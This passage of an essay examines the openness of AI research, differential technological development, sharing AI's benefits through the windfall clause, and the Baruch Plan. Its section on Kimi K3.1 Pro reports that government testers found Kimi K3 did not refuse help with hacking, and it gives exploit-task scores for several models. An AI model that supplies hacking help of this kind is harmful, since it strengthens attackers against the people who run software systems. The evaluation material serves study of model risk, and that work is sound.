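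Bostrom's long-term worry was the period just before someone builds superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose that making the system safe takes six months of work that can start only once everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop and do that work, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken if it stopped. A close race also makes it harder to use a safety method that slows the system down. In the race model Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman, where teams know one another's skill, halving a small lead halves the level of safety the leader chooses.

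Openness makes it less likely that one group will keep all the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this political advantage as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness might help but pointed out two complications.

Making one ingredient of AI a public good can raise the value of owning the ingredients that remain private. When algorithms are free, for example, computing power matters more. Computing power is easy to buy, and governments can partly control it, so openness could give more influence to those who are already rich and powerful.

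The other works in the opposite direction. Suppose building superintelligence takes three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in the time available. A team of ten researchers has a 65 per cent chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret, the team is about 280 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last. Openness therefore gives small groups a better chance of making the final breakthrough, provided they can get enough computing power to use it.

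Bostrom was also sceptical that many AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same public code, their systems may share the same flaw. He added that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

His conclusions depend on what a developer shares.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
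|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and knowledge of risks | Good, if little else leaks out | Outsiders can contribute, and may notice dangers that insiders overlook |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to gain from a project's success have less reason to race it |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Algorithms and source code | Good now, but dangerous close to superintelligence | The leader may lose the chance to pause |
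| Data | Much like source code | Privacy is a further concern |

The case for letting outsiders examine safety is partly psychological. Developers find out quickly if a system performs badly, but they can go on believing it is safe until something goes wrong. Bostrom also thought outsiders would be more inclined than employees to work on safety, because it is a public good.

A developer might try publishing freely at first and stopping later. Bostrom thought this could work if superintelligence was far off, since early results would have spread by then anyway. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share the benefits. Starting out closed may also have value, because it is easier to publish a secret later than to withdraw information that is already public.

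His assessment also depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1 per cent of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to want the benefits of AI sooner. They may even welcome a closer race if it spreads those benefits more widely. For someone who gives equal weight to future generations, the added existential risk matters far more than a few years' delay.

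Bostrom's definition of openness doesn't mention trained weights, which have since become the main subject of the debate. Releasing weights strengthens his worry about rivals catching up, because a rival that downloads them gets a model that another company has already paid to train. If only the algorithm were published, the rival would still have to pay for the computing power to train its own.

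### What to speed up, share or delay

Besides releasing everything or banning it, people can try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. In his 2002 essay, Bostrom thought they had more influence over that order than over whether a technology was ever developed. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop one that promised large profits, especially if it needed no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covers machines that copy themselves in the wild.

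He called his alternative "differential technological development", which means slowing the use of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against dangerous technologies. In biology, he wanted researchers to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors quickly, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. The aim is to have a defence in place before many people can attack.

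Applied to publishing, this supports telling everyone how to build a better sensor for airborne germs. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software should first tell those who can fix it. Someone who finds a way to make a virus deadlier may have good reason not to publish it at all, which is why the open publication of the mousepox research troubled Bostrom. He found it hard to see how open biological research could keep any such discovery from spreading, however dangerous it was.

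The rule is harder to apply to general research. Bostrom noted in his openness paper that basic work on AI usually produces methods with a very wide range of uses, so a developer cannot speed up only the good uses. In 2002 he regarded a discovery that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless it came from countries "we identify as responsible", when he considered it an advantage because of their technological lead. Other countries are unlikely to agree on which countries are responsible.

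In 2002 Nick Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, because it could help people manage other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. By 2017 he gave more attention to the possibility that faster progress would leave too little time to make AI safe. People can use differential development to compare these effects, but they still have to estimate how large each one is.

### China's "international public good"

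The Chinese government applies the term "public good" to AI itself. In the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, Wang, Yu and Liu (2026) quoted President Xi Jinping as saying that AI "should be an international public good that benefits all humanity", which is also the title of their article (*人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品*). Xi has also said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. China's policy, set out in a 2023 initiative, is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system.

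The article uses open models as evidence that China is putting this into practice. It reports that Chinese open models have passed ten billion downloads worldwide, and that cheap, efficient ones such as DeepSeek have broken a monopoly held by a few countries. Wang and colleagues contrast people in the West who treat data as oil, to be owned and extracted, with a Chinese view of it as water, valuable because it flows.

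Open weights come close to meeting the economist's definition of a public good, but several of the article's other examples do not. One is a 60-megawatt computing centre in Kuala Lumpur, which can turn customers away and run only so many jobs at once. Another is a hospital's 15-day course for 21 trainees from five countries. Both are public goods only in the looser sense of things a country provides for others.

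The looser sense may matter more to countries that have no chips. In Beijing Review's *Ai for the common good* (2026), the sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that the technological divide extends from energy and minerals to data centres, standards and expertise. He suggests that public or international bodies could support computing capacity, research networks and general-purpose models. Sharing only a model's weights, which cost nothing to copy, would leave the rest of the divide in place.

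China also proposes to withhold some AI technology. In October 2026 it published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of AI tools that look for security flaws. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and to defence and government systems. A licensing office can stop a sale, but such controls are hard to apply to models whose weights anyone abroad can download.

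### Open release and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Besides low prices, supporters of open release can point out that organisations can run an open model on their own machines and inspect it, and that no foreign company or government can cut them off. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, especially those maintaining old software that security specialists rarely examine.

Against this, AsiaOne points out that once weights have spread, the developer can do little to restrict access, watch for misuse or update the safeguards. The safeguards may be weak to begin with. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not refuse to help with hacking, though it was much less capable than the leading American models. An article in Lawfare argues that freely available models are already so useful for hacking that nobody can now reserve such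 abilities for well-meaning users. If so, restricting any one model does less good, because attackers have alternatives.

Moonshot tried to find a middle way with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne, the company did not want its open weights to strengthen the most advanced hacking abilities in existence. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learned by attempting tasks. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

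It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Each model's score is the share of tasks it solved. The scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

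| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor did three months earlier. The comparison suggests that hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill, so a developer may be unable to remove hacking skill without also damaging programming skill.

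Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a company that runs a closed model can refuse requests or ban customers, so attackers can't necessarily use the model's full abilities. It is better to compare K3.1 Pro with models people can already download. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's model was slightly better at these tasks, so K3.1 Pro may have added less danger than its score suggests.

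The American company Thinking Machines made that kind of comparison when it considered releasing its Inkling models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it asked whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open models. The paper treats staying behind the frontier as important but not sufficient, and recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A developer can publish a model later if defences improve. Moonshot's rule has no such evidence requirement, so it would allow open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones did so first.

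### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

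Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the attacks could help people choose sound methods before relying on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing replacements for its older ones.

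The December weaknesses are in cryptography already in use. An attacker could use a published method straight away, while banks, governments and software companies need much longer to replace their systems. Differential technological development therefore favours delaying publication of the method and speeding up the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing both, and have brought forward their own move to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

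In Bostrom's terms, the two companies have been open about a capability and closed about the technical details. Attackers can learn even from this that there are weaknesses to find. Since the two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third may well do the same. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside America also do such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy gives defenders some extra time, though nobody can say how much.

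The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that customers cannot use them to develop similar attacks. They can do this because they run the models themselves, whereas Moonshot cannot change the copies of K3.1 Pro that others have downloaded. The drawback is that only a few organisations know how the attacks work, while everyone who relies on the affected cryptography bears the risk. Once the world has moved to the new standards, the companies could publish their methods with much less danger.

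## Who is owed a share of the benefits

A company can keep its methods secret and still share what it earns from them. Bostrom thought the developers of superintelligence should promise to share their earnings, in keeping with the common good principle from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. Under that principle, they should work only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals".

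Bostrom's reasons for sharing the benefits were partly moral and partly practical. Everyone would bear the risk, so everyone should share in the gains, which could make the owners very rich and still leave an enormous amount for everybody else. A promise to share would also give developers less reason to race. Bostrom wanted them to commit early, while nobody knew who would win and they would give up little by promising. He would still allow commercial rewards. A firm might keep its profits up to some very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share only what it earned above that.

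### Paying people for the risk they bear

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, developed the moral side of this argument by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who hold quite different theories of fairness. They did not try to establish which theory is correct.

The case for "universal benefit" starts with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds superintelligence and it kills everyone, she will die along with the people who built it. Proponents think fairness requires that she receive a corresponding share of the gains if it goes well. The same applies to everyone else alive at the time, and to anyone else the technology could harm. The larger argument depends on this premise to show that people who bear the risk should also share the profit.

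Compensation for a risk of extinction has to be paid when things go well, because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for being exposed to a danger, especially where compensation after the harm is impossible. They caution that most innovation also helps outsiders, and that charging innovators for the risks they create without crediting them for this help could discourage risks worth taking. If an AI also prevented pandemics, for example, the people it put at risk would already have benefited.

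The amount she should get is not obvious. Suppose superintelligence carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure governments in rich countries use. Each person should then receive $100,000. For 8 billion people that is $800 trillion, more than six years of the world's present output. People in poor countries would probably accept less, because they need the money more, but it would be strange to pay the girl less than an American for the same chance of dying.

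Superintelligence might make such sums affordable. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output could give everybody $40,000 a year. The world economy of 2017 would have to grow 50 to 75 times as large, which means doubling about six times. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once machines can do what human brains do, the economy might double every year or even every month.

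In such a world, they argue, whether the rich are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. A poor state that gives away 0.1 per cent of its income makes little difference, but an extremely rich state that did the same might give everyone on Earth an excellent life. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The argument applies to other values too. A government that cares only slightly about animals may allow factory farming while meat is expensive, but at some level of wealth even slight concern would end it.

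A tiny share of output could satisfy the demand for minimal generosity long before it satisfied the demand for fair compensation. In the economy with the $40,000 incomes, 0.1 per cent of output would be about $6 trillion a year, or some $760 for each of 8 billion people. That would transform the lives of the poorest, but the payments would take more than a century to add up to $100,000.

People also have a selfish reason to share. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar is worth less to people the richer they are, so most people would gain from agreeing beforehand that the winner will pay the losers, as a form of insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. But this insurance appeals least to those who expect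 to win. A few companies already have far better odds than a villager in Azerbaijan, and the agreement would achieve little unless they signed it.

### The windfall clause

Bostrom's colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out how a firm could make its promise binding. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes writing the promise into a contract. It counts profits before income tax and uses 1 per cent of the world's output as a rough threshold for a windfall. A shorter paper of the same name (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives an illustrative scale that works like income tax bands. The middle column of the table assumes world output of about $120 trillion a year.

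| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in today's money | Share of the profit in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

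1. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
2. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion.
3. It owes 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.
4. It therefore donates $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Who should get the money depends on why the firm owes it. If the payment is compensation for a risk that everyone bore equally, everyone should get the same amount, which would be about $60 each for today's population. If it is meant to relieve need, it could go to the tenth of people who live on less than $3 a day. They would get about $600 each, more than half of what they now live on in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open. They want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable, legitimate, and acceptable to the developers who have to sign.

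They argue that signing would cost a firm little. For a firm that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same sum every year for ever, they put the expected cost at $649 million, discounted at about 10 per cent a year. (At exactly 10 per cent it is nearer $1 billion.) By comparison, the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year.

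The comparison makes the clause look cheaper than it is. A low chance of a windfall reduces the clause's expected cost, but it reduces the windfall's expected value by the same proportion. If a firm's investors are relying mainly on a 1 per cent chance of enormous profits, the clause takes nearly a tenth of the expected value of those profits.

The low probability is more useful as a legal argument. The directors of an American company must act in its interests, but courts let them make donations that seem reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the directors had granted only a small chance of it.

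Alphabet, Google's parent company, would already owe a little if it had signed. It made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, it would make about $162 billion a year and owe some $420 million. Its profit would still be about a trillion dollars short of the 20 per cent band. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to Fortune, and would owe nothing.

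But Anthropic's success had already made other companies richer. 凤凰网科技's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained $99.03 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third. So people may make fortunes from an AI company's rising share price years before the company has any profit to share. A clause signed only by Anthropic would have collected none of that money.

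Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, and suggest that the clause could excuse a firm whose taxes were already high. But a firm can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders, while most governments spend taxes on their own citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms would use accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying, and admit that careful drafting would only partly prevent this.

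The clause is voluntary, so firms also need a reason to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) identifies this as a key difficulty, along with the need for firms to believe one another's promises. It considers whether the clause could reduce the pressure on competing firms to release AI before it is safe. The illustrative scale would probably do little to reduce that pressure. It would barely lower the enmity between rivals in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because a winner that kept nine-tenths of its profit and gave the rest to humanity at large would leave its rivals almost as badly off as before.

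### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, which was stricter than a windfall clause. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation still describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". When OpenAI set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Any returns above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit.

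On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received about 26 per cent of it. Microsoft has about 27 per cent, and other investors and employees have the rest, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk and others opposed it.

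The change helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if OpenAI does extremely well, which is the case the common good principle is mainly about. Suppose the old limits had added up to $2 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now receive $260 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever its rights to further shares brought in.

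The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was nonetheless worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to acquire more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that this made it the richest charity in the United States. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved another $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

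Divided equally among the world's population, the whole stake would come to about $21 a person. The foundation does not plan to hand it out that way. It funds work such as curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, which may well do more good than giving everyone $21. But its directors decide what benefits humanity, and nobody outside the foundation can demand a share.

### Five arguments for a claim that everyone holds

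Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that people do have a claim to a share of the benefits. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, finally demonstrated a similar tool of his own in public, and within a decade it was part of ordinary medical practice. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern seat belt. Volvo let every other manufacturer use the design for free, and seat belts have since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

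Their "Central Claim" is that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning technology that transforms many areas of life and can do enormous good. To benefit materially, people must actually get something, such as money or a service they can use; a theoretical opportunity is not enough. They distinguish this from a right to a say in governing the technology. They think such a right probably exists as well, but a company could satisfy the Central Claim in full without giving any outsider a vote.

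Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and say that their views are not necessarily the company's. Their conclusion is inconvenient for their employer, which would be among those with a duty to share. But they do not say how much it would owe or in what form, and they accept that selling a product at prices most people can afford may sometimes be enough.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights draws on Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They rely on a modest set of rights, such as those to food, healthcare, shelter and education. If a technology is the only way to secure one of these, or the best available way, the people who need it have a claim to it. During an epidemic, that claim can override a drug owner's right to exclusive control.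 They concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary in this way, though they may become so, partly because people expect more from a decent life as technology improves. They also concede that the duty to meet these claims may fall on states first and pass to companies only when states fail, and that the claims end once everyone's basic needs are met.

Beneficence, the duty to do good for others, has no such upper limit. Act consequentialists believe that people must always do whatever leads to the best outcome, so they would condemn a developer who let a few people keep benefits that could have helped billions. Because many philosophers find that theory too demanding, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh fall back on a weaker principle, that people should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. They answer the objection that building advanced AI is extremely expensive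 by arguing that the expense is small compared with the good it could do.

That reply makes the weaker principle much less attractive. Losing an arm is a small loss compared with a thousand deaths, but few people would say that someone who gave an arm to save a thousand lives had sacrificed little. The principle works better once the technology exists and has paid for itself, when letting another million people use it may really be cheap.

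The argument from luck starts with the fact that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. Many people think it unjust for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, whatever caused the difference. If so, people with good luck have a duty to help reduce the inequality. One objection is that they could do this with money instead of technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that access to steam power, electricity and the internet greatly affected which countries prospered, and that rich countries are not transferring enough money. They acknowledge that someone can think the lottery of birth is unfair and still deny that anybody has a duty to correct it.

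Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fourth argument concerns what they call the global tree of knowledge. Modern AI relies on the logic of Leibniz and Boole and on centuries of other people's discoveries. Scientists have long expected those who draw on this shared knowledge to add to it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think developers should do the same. Usually that would mean publishing, but where publication is dangerous, a developer could provide useful services instead. Developers also rely on people working now, including miners, teachers and the taxpayers who fund universities, many of whom get less than a fair return. *Democratising AI* (2023) makes a related point about models that generate text and images. Their training data took centuries of human effort to produce, and the paper treats a share of the profits as a way to acknowledge that work.

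It is less clear what developers owe to a fisher on a remote island or a small child, who may have contributed nothing. One possible answer is that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, so anyone who uses them up owes something to everyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this argument but prefer a practical one. They reason that nobody could work out each person's contribution, so the best policy is to make sure everyone benefits. That may be the sensible way to run a scheme, but it does not show that the fisher has earned a share.

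The last argument is about the rules of the world economy. People cannot opt out of these rules, which powerful states enforce and which strongly affect their lives. Some of the rules look plainly unfair. For example, whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil, and foreign buyers will treat the sale as valid. About 650 million people are hungry, and malnutrition has stunted the growth of 150 million children. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a duty to improve it, especially those who profit from it and have the power to help. AI companies fit that description, but so do oil companies and banks. The argument would also lose its force if governments made the rules fair, which they could do without doing anything about AI.

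### Whom each argument covers

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that none of their five arguments is decisive alone, but they believe that the five converge in giving everyone a claim to a share of the benefits. Three imaginary people show how far the arguments converge: a poor fisher on a remote island, someone who mines minerals for computer chips in a poor country, and a retired teacher living comfortably in Switzerland.

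| Ground for a claim | Fisher | Miner | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Yes, while basic needs are unmet | Yes, while basic needs are unmet | No |
| Beneficence | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly |
| Luck of birth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared knowledge | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Unjust global rules | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Bearing the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The miner has a claim on every ground, so the case for sharing with the world's poor workers is very strong. The teacher was born lucky and benefits from the global economy, so on those two grounds the teacher is more likely to owe something than to be owed it. Of the five arguments, only beneficence covers all three people. It is also the least suited to supporting an entitlement, because a duty to do good does not usually give any particular person the right to demand it.

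The last row of the table is the argument about the girl in Azerbaijan. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list it among further considerations that they do not have space to develop, but it is the simplest way to show that everybody is owed a share. It applies only to dangerous technologies, so nobody could use it to claim a share of the benefits of the seat belt.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to the argument from shared knowledge. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street for a day. Nozick thought that even if you had enjoyed listening for months, you had no obligation to give up a day when your turn came, because you never agreed to the scheme. A developer might similarly argue that it owes nothing for inherited knowledge such as calculus,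 because it never agreed to receive it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the passive listeners in Nozick's example, deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This answers Nozick's example, but the same argument applies to a great many other people. A plumber also makes a living from physics that others discovered, and most people would say that the plumber has settled the debt by paying taxes and doing useful work. AI companies pay taxes and sell useful products too. Showing that they owe more would require showing that they take far more from the common stock of knowledge than they return, and the tree metaphor gives no way to measure either amount.

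They also point out that Nozick was asking whether others could force you to contribute. Perhaps you ought to take your turn even though nobody may force you to. This reply preserves the duty, but a duty that nobody may enforce supports a voluntary promise, such as the windfall clause, much better than it supports a tax.

Nozick's objection that unrequested benefits create no debts does not affect the argument from risk, which is about people endangered without their consent. Someone can accept the objection and still believe that whoever endangers these people owes them something.

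### Property and incentives

Inventors might claim that what they make is theirs. Nozick gave the example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials that anyone can get, and will sell it only on his own terms. People who cannot afford the drug are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it. The same could be said of the Chamberlens, whose secrecy left women in other doctors' care no worse off than before.

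Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors deserve a reward, and note that Article 27 protects their interests too. Everyone can have a claim to some of the benefits while some people have a claim to much more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the view that an inventor may keep all of them. Owning something means that everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and they find it hard to see how one person's work could impose that duty on the whole world, particularly when many others contributed. A defender of property could answer that this problem applies to all ownership, and that most people still think a baker owns the bread.

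The stronger reply is that superintelligence differs from Nozick's drug, which leaves other people no worse off. A machine that might kill everyone makes others worse off as soon as its developer switches it on, even if the disaster never happens. The developer therefore cannot defend exclusive ownership by saying that outsiders have lost nothing.

Sharing could also discourage invention. Developers who expect to give away too much may build less, leaving less to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat this as a practical question of how to design institutions, and cite work on several ways to handle it. The economist Michael Kremer, for instance, proposed in 1998 that governments buy patents from inventors and let anyone use the inventions, which would give the public cheap access. This approach works better for a drug than for an AI model that would be dangerous to publish.

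Ordinary markets already spread most of the gains from innovation. William Nordhaus, another economist, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, people will get most of the benefit through cheaper and better products, without any special scheme. Alphabet says its Gemini app has a billion users, Xinhua reports. But about two billion people have no internet access, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will reach them or design products for them. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over many competitive industries, whereas the kind of windfall O'Keefe and his colleagues had in mind would arise because one firm kept far more of the value than usual.

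Under their scale, such a firm would still have a reason to grow, because it would always keep at least half of each extra dollar. A smaller prize could slow invention, which economists usually count as a loss, but with a dangerous technology it could also make developers a little less willing to cut corners on safety. In the $5 trillion example, the clause reduces the prize by about a tenth, so neither effect is likely to be large.

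## What happened when things were held in common

Even if everyone is owed a share in a powerful technology, there may be no workable way to provide one. Since 1945 governments have tried to put several things under common control, including atomic energy, the deep seabed, the Moon and, in a weaker sense, the human genome. They have also protected the ozone layer without anybody owning it. These cases show what happens to such efforts when a few countries or companies are far more capable than the rest, though none of them closely resembles superintelligence.

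### The Baruch Plan

Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving it up.

The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Power stations and bombs both depend on uranium and much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and be the only body allowed to do anything dangerous with it. The Authority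 would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. "Now, if ever, is the time to act for the common good," he told the commission in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the main argument for ownership, which was that if only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. But he left most mining to private companies and added penalties for violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

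| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| Uranium mining | The Authority | Mostly private companies | States |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
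| Punishment for violators | Not specified | Swift, and no state may veto it | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

Baruch fought hardest over the veto. He pointed out that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. Delegates privately called this part of the plan "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought it was also irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved.

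The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, while the United States went on making bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secret uranium reserves and its secret scientific progress, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone knew whether the controls worked. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet Union later offered to accept prohibition and control at the same time but still rejected the majority's version of control.

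The commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

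### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb because the United States had too few troops to defend Europe without it. They also expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

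Goodwill might also not have been enough, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can endanger the other. Suppose the Americans had to visit 60 sites to be confident there was no secret bomb factory, while the Soviet Union thought revealing more than 30 would let the American air force destroy its whole programme. No number of visits would then satisfy both, even if neither side meant to cheat or attack.

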